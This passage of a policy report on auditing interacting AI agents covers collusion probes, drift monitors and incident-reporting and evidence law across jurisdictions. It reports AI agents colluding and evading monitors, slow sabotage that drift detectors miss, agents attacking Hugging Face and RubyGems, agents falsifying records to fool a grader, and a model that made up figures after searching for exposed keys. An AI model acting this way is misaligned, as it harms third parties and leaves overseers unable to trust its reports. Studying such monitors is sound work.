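Tests of collusion monitors come closer to the problem. Some of these monitors use a probe, a small program that reads the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. Earlier studies reported AUROC scores close to 1, but every colluding agent in them had been instructed to collude, and none of the honest agents had. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, added agents that received the instruction and refused, and found that two detectors had mostly been detecting the instruction. A published probe could not tell the refusers from the colluders, and another detector, which they rebuilt, flagged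 85 per cent of the refusers and 88 per cent of the colluders.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe on agents that all had the same instruction and could choose whether to follow it. Its AUROC was 0.73 with the instruction removed. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it caught 45 per cent of attempts. In the example above, that would mean four or five real cases among about 1,004 alerts. A monitor that read only the public discussion caught 5 per cent, largely because no colluder argued openly for the group's secret aim in 57 per cent of attempts. The probe also needs access to the model's internals, which an auditor from another company would rarely have.

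Collusion that nobody ordered may be even harder to detect. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) tested probes on agents that approved one another's work without being able to check it properly. Three probes did no better than chance, and another had a weak positive result. Only two of the 229 cases the researchers counted as collusion contained an explicit statement of it, and some of the others may have been bad judgement.

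All these detectors need data, but *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) found that agent systems produce too few logs, traces and performance measures compared with older kinds of networked software.

### Simulated populations

Simulation lets an auditor test a monitor before relying on it. The auditor can run a population of simulated agents many times without a fault to learn the normal range of behaviour, then introduce a fault and count how often the monitor detects it. Repeating the tests with 40 per cent of the records deleted would show how much the monitor's performance depends on full visibility.

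In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) carried out the first two steps. Their basic simulation had five agents that asked one another questions and remembered the answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had fixed answers and 10 had answers that changed over time. The monitor asked every agent the same questions, measured how the answers differed and reduced the result to one number for the whole group. It raised an alarm when this number moved too far from its average over an earlier period.

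When that period was fixed, the monitor kept raising false alarms because the agents were learning, as intended. Using the most recent 200 steps removed most of these alarms. The updated monitor also caught an agent that switched to giving false answers over 10 steps. But when the agent made the same switch over 800 steps, the false answers gradually became part of what the monitor treated as normal, and it largely missed the attack even though the other agents became less accurate.

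Helm and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that enough saboteurs acting slowly enough can shift a group by any amount up to a certain limit without noticeably raising the rate of alarms. They suspect, but have not proved, that every monitor must either flag honest learning or miss slow sabotage. Their monitor had access to every agent, so one with gaps in its data would probably do worse.

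The researchers replaced the language model with a simple formula so that they could repeat the experiment hundreds of times. The two versions behaved similarly in their comparison, but real agents have tools, plans and different underlying models. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well simulations match real deployments, and Reid and colleagues recommend updating simulations regularly as the surrounding agents change. For now, simulation is more useful for rejecting monitors than for approving them, because a monitor that misses a planted fault in a small, fully visible population is unlikely to find it in a large one.

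### Why there is no agreed threshold

An auditor who has measured a group's behaviour still has to decide whether it is harmful. There is no general standard for this, partly because normal behaviour keeps changing, as it did in Helm and colleagues' simulation. If an auditor sets the baseline after agents have begun to keep prices high, high prices count as normal.

Whether a departure from normal matters also depends on what the group was supposed to achieve. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing collusion, therefore starts from an explicit shared objective. It measures how far the agents fell short of that objective and calculates what would have happened if some of them had acted differently. This suits a team with one task, but in the booking example the buyer wants a low fare and the sellers want a high one, so there is no single objective.

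The reproduction number shows whether a behaviour is spreading or declining, with the threshold at 1. It doesn't show whether the behaviour is harmful, because a useful programming technique can spread among agents just as a cheat does. The four-fifths test for hiring gives a clearer threshold for harm, but it covers only one kind of harm in one area of law.

The right threshold for an alarm also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the example with 1,009 alerts, reviewers check about 112 alerts for each harmful group they find, so the work is worthwhile only if finding one group is worth more than about 112 reviews. A travel platform that pays the reviewers and a traveller who pays the inflated fares would probably disagree about whether the work is worthwhile.

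## What different countries require to be recorded and reported

Auditors have no agreed measure of when a group of agents is doing harm, so what each company records and reports depends largely on the law that applies to it. The European Union has the most detailed rules, and the 2026 incidents were their first serious test. The United States has no federal duty to report AI incidents, although some states have rules for extreme cases. Nearly everywhere, each company has duties only for its own model or system.

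### Whom the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies to any provider that sells an AI system or model in the EU, wherever it is based. It also applies to deployers in the EU, and to providers and deployers elsewhere if someone uses their system's output in the EU. In the booking example, it covers the German and Irish companies and very probably the American travel service, whose agent sends its results to Germany. The Singapore pricing service could argue that it is outside the Act, because the Act's preamble refers to output *intended* for use in the EU and the company may not have known there was a German buyer.

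Even so, the Act does not require any of the four to keep a log of the booking. Its logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or run critical infrastructure, and flight booking is not on the list.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act states what the logs are for, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system in use, but for most systems it does not list the fields the logs must contain. A log could therefore comply without referring to the previous step in a chain of agents, so the companies in that chain could all meet their duties without leaving a trail that an auditor could follow.

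These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nugteren notes in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that a political agreement on a package of amendments has postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Until 2 December 2027, an employer whose agents reject applicants has no logging duty under the Act, though other laws may require some records.

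### Reports on the most capable models

Separate duties have applied since August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model is one of them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

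The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that many of these terms are vague or undefined.

Providers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's deadlines for reporting an incident start when the provider becomes aware of it.

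| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The provider then has to send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports must include a timeline, the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis. This is close to what an auditor would want, but the company under examination writes the reports and has only its own records.

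### How the 2026 incidents fit these rules

The attack on Hugging Face fits best. OpenAI established on 20 July that its agents were responsible, so if the attack counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, a first report was due by 25 July. OpenAI did report this attack to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

OpenAI treated the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that the models behaved in ways nobody intended, rather than as a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit cleanly into any of the Code's categories. If a category had applied, the reporting deadline would probably have passed in July, since someone at OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki by the start of that month.

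News outlets disagree on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. On 7 September, commenting on the wiki, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, drawing on Reuters, took this to mean a report on the wiki. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) repeats the confirmation but does not make clear which incident the report covered. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki. The accounts would differ in this way if Regnier was referring to the Hugging Face report, as he may have been. Euractiv's account is probably more reliable because it is later and distinguishes between the incidents, but it is hard to confirm because such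 reports go to the authorities and not to the public.

The third case involves RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. On 11 September, independent researchers disclosed that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident but had not received a formal report.

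Euractiv and Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, both describe this as a failure to send a report the Act required. That may go too far, because the definition depends on harm, and OpenAI says there was none. Euractiv itself notes that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be. If the researchers are right, the agents attempted a cyberattack, but it is unclear whether a failed attempt counts as a "breach".

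Outsiders revealed both the wiki and the RubyGems activity. A provider that monitors its agents poorly has fewer reports to file, because the deadlines start only when it becomes aware of an incident.

### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a provider for supplying incomplete information. The three OpenAI incidents began before the Commission had these powers, although the reporting duty already applied. It is unclear whether the Commission could fine OpenAI for a report that was due before August, but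 it could fine the company for an incomplete answer to a question the Commission asks now.

So far, the Commission has mostly requested information. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, Regnier publicly raised the possibility of a model recall and told providers to "get their house in order", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

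In October the EU AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents during testing. In Anthropic's case, a Claude model had gained access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The office also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU.

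Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. As of 6 December it had not announced a formal investigation, a fine or a market restriction over these incidents.

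Two members of the European Parliament who lead its working group on AI want stronger oversight. Brando Benifei argued that the AI Office should obtain access to models and run its own evaluations instead of relying on companies' reports, according to Benton's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*. Michael McNamara said the Office needs more staff and resources. The outside inquiry at OpenAI supports both points, since OpenAI decided what the investigators could see and examining one incident took a great deal of computing.

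### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

OpenAI never released the model that ran about 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this view, OpenAI had to guard against losing control of the model even while testing it.

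Some lawyers dispute that the Act reaches this far, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market". Article 2 gives this argument some support, because it excludes research, testing and development that take place before a provider puts a model on the market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, which hardly describes an agent that breaks out of a laboratory test.

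The Commission could respond with two arguments. First, the other 5 per cent of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, so OpenAI had duties for at least one of the models in the attack. Second, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, so the same duties would apply to the unreleased model if it came from the same run as a released one. The Commission would have a much weaker case if the unreleased model came from a separate run.

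A later incident might involve only an unreleased model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Bloomberg's sources were more confident about the Commission's position, suggesting that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption.

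Even if the duties apply, the Commission's strongest power, a recall, may be of little use. A recall has no effect on a model that is not on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also warned that a provider can say it has shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit suggested that regulators specify which safeguards they could require, such as limits on internet access until a provider has fixed a safety problem. Such a limit would address the 2026 incidents more directly than a recall, because the agents needed the internet to reach every outside target.

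### The United States

No American law required OpenAI to disclose its incidents, according to Fortune. After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress from both parties proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models (OECD, *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation*, 2026). This power would not by itself give auditors any records.

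California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the 2026 incidents.

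Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. He is almost certainly right about the wiki, because SB 53 mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. The Hugging Face attack is less clear. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents did try to falsify their records, but mostly to fool an automatic grader. California would still have to show an increased risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

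SB 53's reporting duty covers unreleased models more clearly than the AI Act does. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summary covers risks and is not a record of what happened.

State attorneys general can investigate even if no reporting duty applies. Fifteen states have demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face attack be preserved, and California's attorney general is reportedly investigating, according to The Next Web. Such a demand can be more useful to an auditor than an incident report because it can protect the original logs from scheduled deletion.

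### OpenAI's voluntary framework

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published its own procedure for disclosing misalignment. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the company's safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. The table is based on *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

| Track | When OpenAI promises to publish |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
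| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Later, with no fixed deadline |

The framework covers misbehaviour without measurable harm, which the EU's Code leaves out. OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain. It published six earlier incidents at the same time. In one, a model could not find the earnings data a user wanted, so it searched for exposed access keys and then made up the figures. In another, agents uploaded a workbook to public websites so that other agents could fetch it, although their instructions allowed only local files. These cases would probably not have triggered a report under the Code. The earliest dated from October 2025, so OpenAI took about eleven months to make it public.

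The deadlines are weakest for the cases that matter most to outsiders. The slowest track generally covers complex incidents involving third parties, and the wiki, RubyGems and Hugging Face cases all involved third parties. OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating but does not commit to doing so, and legal or security obligations can delay the details.

OpenAI also makes every disclosure decision itself. If reviewers overrule an employee who wants to disclose an incident, the employee can appeal to senior leadership. This appeal is a poor safeguard if Reuters' sources are right that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept quiet. The company says it wants to work with other developers, researchers and regulators on more objective criteria. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether a failure to disclose an incident breaks the framework.

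### China, Singapore and the United Kingdom

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). China's wider cybersecurity rules apply whether or not AI is involved. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Since November 2025, operators have also had to report major cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. These deadlines are much shorter than the EU Code's. They would suit a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but agents posting test answers on an old wiki might not count as a major incident in China either.

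In January 2026, Singapore launched a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, the first government framework written specifically for agents. It is voluntary and does not require incident reporting.

The United Kingdom has no law that specifically requires AI developers to report incidents. Its data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data that puts people at risk, and EU law has a similar rule. This duty can fall on the victim of an attack, so if agents stole personal data from a company, that company could have less time to report the theft than the company running the agents.

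| Jurisdiction | Duty to report AI incidents | Deadline for first report | Do its AI rules mention interacting agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, for the most capable models; later for high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Yes |
| United States (federal) | No | None | No |
| California | Yes, for extreme cases | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | No |
| New York | From January 2027 | 72 hours | No |
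| China | Yes | 1 to 4 hours for major cybersecurity incidents | Not in these reporting rules |
| Singapore | No | None | Yes, in voluntary guidance |
| United Kingdom | No | None | No |

### What the rules require for interacting agents

Singapore's framework warns that one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others. Nugteren, who works at Microsoft AI, identifies two main references to the risks of interacting agents in EU documents. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse, after release, how their systems interact with other AI systems. The Code of Practice lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies that providers of the most capable models should test for, and calls for techniques to keep "ecosystems" of agents safe.

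Both rules still apply to one provider at a time, so, like any separate check on each agent, they can miss risks that arise only when agents are combined. Nugteren cites an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which a pair of models produced vulnerable software in 43 per cent of cases, compared with less than 3 per cent for either model alone. The experiment studied deliberate misuse and used models that are now old, so its figures are weak evidence about ordinary use today.

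Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would close part of this gap. If several components or agents together influence a high-risk decision, regulators would assess them as a single system. In the hiring example, an employer that linked three screening agents could not defend the process by pointing out that each stage passed the four-fifths test. But as Nugteren notes, the guidelines would not cover harm caused by the interaction of separately controlled agents when no single arrangement has a high-risk purpose. They would therefore not cover the pricing agents in the booking example, to which competition law is more likely to apply.

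Reporting is also fragmented. A model's provider reports to the AI Office, while the provider of a high-risk system will report to a national authority. Each can describe only what is in its own logs, so no authority receives a full account. Nugteren adds that companies would struggle to diagnose such failures even with complete logs. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, AI systems correctly identified the agent responsible for a failed task 53.5 per cent of the time, and the decisive step only 14.2 per cent of the time. Current models may do better, but a provider with a quarter of the logs has a harder task than the systems in that study.

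People outside the AI providers sometimes see a pattern that no provider can. Nugteren criticises the draft guidelines on high-risk incidents for giving users and researchers no way to report an incident. For general-purpose models, the AI Office has since opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other providers' models, according to Mätzler. The host of a site like DseWiki might now have somewhere to complain, if they can tell that the visitors are AI agents.

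### Who is liable when one agent calls another?

In the booking example, contracts would settle much of the dispute. If the American travel service agreed to supply a refundable ticket for no more than €1,500, the German company can claim against it without proving which agent made the mistake. The travel service can then pursue the Singapore or Irish company under its own contracts. The German company mainly needs a record of what its agent asked for, because it may have no claim if the agent left out the price limit.

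People outside the contracts have a harder time. Anita Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, examines what happens when an agent from company X hands work to one from company Y, which calls a third from company Z, and the combination injures someone. Three established doctrines could apply, but each runs into difficulty:

- Under the component parts doctrine, a court would ask who assembled the product. X's agent chose Y's while it was running, and Y's agent then chose Z's, so X's developers may never have heard of either.
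- An employer or principal can be liable for acts it authorised an agent to do. No person at X authorised this particular combination.
- A court can hold several wrongdoers liable together, but it needs evidence of what each contributed. Without a record of every handover, the victim may be unable to provide it.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Where several companies are involved, the wording denies all of them this defence, though Srinivasan objects that the law does not specify which one loses it. The more serious problem is that each company can still blame another, and the victim may have no records to disprove the claim.

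The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, is better suited to chains of agents. A "component" can be either built into a product or connected to it with the manufacturer's authorisation or consent. A developer that lets its agent choose partners from a public directory has arguably consented to those partners. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them.

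But the directive compensates only individuals, for harm such as injury, property damage or lost data, so neither the German company seeking to recover €400 nor Hugging Face could use it. A manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that it did not put the product on the market, which raises the same difficulty with unreleased models as the AI Act does. Gori told Soares that a manufacturer can argue a product left its control against its will. He asked whether it should be enough for an AI provider to say it did not want the outcome, or whether someone should examine what the provider did to prevent it.

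Srinivasan proposes mandatory logs at every handover, verifiable identities that link each agent to its developer, and explicit rules for dividing liability. One option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise. Victims would then know whom to sue, and that developer would have a reason to choose partners that keep good records. The rule would work well if one agent clearly directed the others, but in the booking, the German agent chose the American one, which chose the Singapore and Irish ones, so two developers could each say the other's agent was in charge.

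## Obtaining evidence held in another country

A liability rule is of little use if the records needed to settle the case are on a server in another country. A state can have jurisdiction to prescribe rules for a foreign company, but its jurisdiction to enforce them normally ends at its border. In the booking example, a German official would have no authority to go to the United States and demand access to the travel service's servers.

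States narrow this gap by using their power over whatever a company has in their territory. If the travel service has an office or a bank account in Germany, a German authority with the necessary powers can threaten penalties there until the company hands over its records, wherever it stores them. If it has nothing in Germany, the authority needs the company's consent or help from the American government. Governments have set up several ways to provide such help, nearly all for criminal investigations.

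### Mutual legal assistance

Under a mutual legal assistance treaty, one government asks another to collect evidence for it. These treaties cover almost any kind of evidence, including documents, testimony and items seized in searches. A German prosecutor's request for data held by an American provider goes to the Office of International Affairs in the US Department of Justice. If the prosecutor wants the content of messages, American lawyers have to persuade an American judge to issue a warrant. The provider then gives the data to the American authorities, who forward it to Germany.

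Requests for evidence held in another country can take months, and some take more than a year, according to *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), a report by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council. The US Department of Justice's *Performance Budget FY 2027 Congressional Submission* says that its international office "cannot keep up with the ever-growing demand". The department was asking for money, so it had a reason to stress the workload, but judicial authorities in the EU also complain of delays. In a survey for Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), 73 per cent of them named the length of the procedure as a main problem with requests to non-EU countries.

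In the same survey, 41 per cent of authorities had found in 2024 that data they wanted from a foreign provider no longer existed. Another 43 per cent had not requested data from foreign providers that year, so the share among those that had was about 72 per cent (41 ÷ 57). The data was already gone when the authorities requested it, so a faster treaty procedure alone would not have saved it.

Police often avoid the treaty process by asking providers directly. In Europol and Eurojust's sample of 303,289 cross-border requests from 2024, 76 per cent succeeded. But 82 per cent of the requests went to Google and Meta, which have staff who handle such requests every day, so the success rate is a poor guide to how a small pricing service in Singapore would respond.

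### The CLOUD Act and its agreements

The CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, has two parts. The first confirms that American investigators can order a communications or cloud provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data wherever it is stored. Daskal (2026), in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act*, stresses that this did not change the legal standards investigators must meet, such as the need for a warrant to read messages. A provider can ask a court to cancel a demand that conflicts with foreign law. But the Act's own procedure for this is available only if the foreign country has an agreement with the United States under the second part, according to the law firm CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*. Germany has no such agreement.

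These agreements let a foreign government send orders for stored data or live wiretaps directly to American providers in cases of serious crime, but the orders may not target Americans. According to the legal publication Lawfare, only two exist, with the United Kingdom (in force since 2022) and Australia (since 2024). British police send their requests through a unit at the Home Office, as The Record's *United Kingdom given right to directly request data from American companies* explains. The US Justice Department's promise of "more timely and efficient access" does not specify a deadline.

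Britain had made 20,142 requests under the agreement by October 2024, but only 37 were production orders for stored communications, Lawfare reports. Most of the rest were for wiretaps. Britain has therefore rarely used the agreement to collect old records, which are what an auditor needs. US talks with the EU and Canada have stalled, and participants in DFRLab's workshops blamed the freeze in the EU talks on political tension between Washington and Brussels.

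### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

Since 18 August 2026, an EU regulation has allowed a judicial authority in one EU country to order a service provider in another to produce or preserve data. These orders apply wherever the data is stored, according to Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026). The provider's home authorities have a smaller role than under a treaty. The regulation covers telecoms, messaging and domain services, and online services that let users interact or store data. Foreign companies that offer these services in the EU must name a representative there.

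*The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) describes who can order a provider to hand over each type of data. A prosecutor can order a provider to identify a customer. Orders for traffic data (who contacted whom, and when) or for content need a judge's approval. For these orders, the offence must also carry a maximum prison sentence of at least three years or be on a list that consists mainly of attacks on information systems. The provider has 10 days to comply, or 8 hours in an emergency. An authority that is not ready to request the data can have it preserved for 60 days, and then for another 30. Penalties for providers can reach 2 per cent of worldwide turnover.

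Authorities had begun issuing orders by late September, although some countries were still adopting the laws they needed, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026). Ireland, where most large foreign technology companies have their EU offices, passed its law only on 15 July.

The Regulation also conflicts with American law. The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids American providers to give the content of messages directly to foreign governments, so a provider could break one law by obeying the other. A European court can weigh the two countries' interests and lift an order, but DFRLab found no case law on how judges will do this, and most participants in its workshop expected little from the procedure. Microsoft funded DFRLab's report and would benefit from an EU–US agreement, but the conflict is plain from the two laws. Until someone resolves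 it, investigators who want content from an American provider may have to go back to requesting it under a treaty.

### The Budapest Convention's second protocol

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime had 82 parties in June 2026. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* would let criminal investigators ask foreign providers directly for subscriber information, such as a customer's name and address, and ask foreign registrars who owns a domain name. A provider would have 30 days to answer before the investigators could turn to its government. The protocol would also allow faster requests between governments for traffic data, immediate cooperation in emergencies, and joint investigations.

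The protocol is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications. The foreword to Europol and Eurojust's report said it was expected to start in August 2026, but only four of the 52 signatories had ratified it by then. Of the four countries in the booking, Germany and the United States have signed it, but Ireland and Singapore have not.

Subscriber information would have helped identify who rented the cloud servers behind the posts on DseWiki, but it would not have included the agents' logs.

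A newer United Nations convention on cybercrime is further from taking effect. According to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026), 96 countries have signed it, not including the United States, but only three of the required 40 have ratified it.

### Audits without a suspected crime

A regulator that wants to check whether a company's agents stay within their limits usually has no crime to investigate, so it cannot use the e-Evidence Regulation, a CLOUD Act agreement or the Budapest protocol. The 2003 EU–US agreement on mutual legal assistance is slightly wider, but it covers requests from administrative authorities only if they are considering a prosecution or a referral to prosecutors.

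This restriction matters most for collective behaviour. If pricing agents drive up fares without any agreement between them, the auditor needs records from every seller but may have no offence to name in a request for them.

Regulators can make access to records a condition of selling in their market, as the EU does when it demands information from providers of general-purpose models. They can also ask a foreign counterpart for help. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a national data-protection authority must answer another's request within a month. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets the Federal Trade Commission gather evidence for foreign agencies investigating unfair or deceptive practices, though the commission can decline.

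If the German company's contract with the American travel service includes a right to audit, the German company can obtain records that its regulator cannot demand. The right does not extend to the Singapore company unless the travel service secured a similar right from that supplier.

### What can block a transfer

A company that wants to cooperate may still be unable to send its records abroad. The GDPR allows personal data to leave the EU only on certain legal grounds, and under Article 48 a foreign court's order is not enough by itself. In the booking, these rules could stop an American investigator from obtaining the employee's request, but they would not stop American records from reaching Germany.

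Data localisation laws require companies to keep certain data inside a country, though some allow a copy to leave. China's Data Security Law goes further by forbidding companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval.

Trade secrets raise a different problem, because the Singapore service may fear that a competitor will learn its pricing method from a German case file. A regulator can promise confidentiality, but the company may have no easy way to enforce that promise in Germany. State secrecy leaves less room for negotiation. If one of the agents worked for a defence ministry, the government could refuse a request on security grounds, and the auditor might not learn what kind of record was missing.

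Companies and governments can sometimes negotiate past these obstacles, but they cannot recover deleted data. No EU-wide law has required companies to keep communications data for investigators since the EU's Court of Justice struck down the previous one in 2014. The GDPR also bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A company can therefore lawfully delete evidence that an auditor needs.

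### Four records in four countries

Suppose a German regulator learns of the €1,900 charge 14 days after the booking and wants all four companies' records. The Irish company keeps its records for five years because EU anti-money-laundering law requires payment companies to do so. The other retention periods in the table are assumptions.

| Record | Route in a regulatory audit | Route if prosecutors suspect fraud | Kept for |
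|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, Germany | An order under German law, or the company's consent | A search or an order under German law | 180 days |
| Travel service, United States | Consent, the buyer's contract, or help from an American agency | A treaty request | 90 days |
| Pricing service, Singapore | Consent, or the travel service's contract | A request to Singapore's government | 30 days |
| Payment service, Ireland | A request to an Irish regulator | A treaty request | 5 years |

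German prosecutors seeking a payment record from Ireland would need to use mutual legal assistance, an older procedure. Prosecutors in most EU countries can use the European Investigation Order, a standard request for evidence from another member state, but Ireland and Denmark do not take part. The e-Evidence Regulation would not apply either, because it excludes financial services, which under EU law include payments. The record would probably still exist when the request arrived.

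Fraud carries up to five years in prison in Germany, so the offence is serious enough for an e-Evidence order. But the Regulation may not cover the American travel service, because a company that only sells tickets is not a messaging or storage provider. For the same reason, the Stored Communications Act probably would not stop the travel service from handing over its own records voluntarily. American courts have held that an airline does not become a communications provider by selling tickets on its website.

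The fare records in Singapore would probably be lost first. The German company's records list only the American service. The label T-1 in Kühlewind and Birkholz's design is passed forward with the task, so the German company could not use it to find out who received the task later. The regulator learns about the pricing service only when the American company answers. If the answer takes 10 days, the regulator has six days left to reach Singapore before the fare records disappear. If it takes six months through a treaty, the Singapore records will have been gone for five months, and the American ones will have expired too unless someone asked for them to be preserved.

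The German company can reduce this risk by asking the travel service, on the day the employee complains, to keep its records and to pass the same request to every supplier involved in the booking. The request needs no treaty and discloses nothing new to the regulator. If the Singapore records are lost anyway, nobody may be able to show whether a refundable ticket for less than €1,500 was on offer, although the airline might have its own fare history.

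### Checking records without moving them

When records cannot leave a country, the auditor can go to them. METR's researchers, for example, read OpenAI's transcripts on the company's premises. A foreign regulator would usually need permission from the host state as well as the company. In Switzerland, it is a crime to perform official acts for a foreign state without authorisation. Governments can agree to such visits if they have enough reason. In 2022, American inspectors went to Hong Kong to examine the audit papers of Chinese companies. China had agreed to the inspections while those companies faced removal from American stock exchanges.

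An auditor can also send every company the same query to run on its own records, instead of sending a person. Each company returns only a total, such as the number of tickets that cost more than the customer's limit. Totals can still reveal individual records. If a company's total falls from 214 to 213 when the auditor excludes one customer's only booking, that booking was over the limit. Companies can guard against this by refusing queries that differ from earlier ones by only a few records, or by adding a little random noise to each answer.

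Secure multiparty computation hides even the separate totals. Suppose travel services A, B and C sold 12, 7 and 5 tickets above their customers' limits, and none wants to disclose its number. Each service splits its number into three random-looking shares that add up to it when only the last two digits of the sum are kept, so that 112 becomes 12. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two services.

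| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Sum of shares, less multiples of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's number | 45 | 80 | 87 | 12 |
| B's number | 31 | 9 | 67 | 7 |
| C's number | 58 | 22 | 25 | 5 |
| Total each company publishes | 34 | 11 | 79 | 24 |

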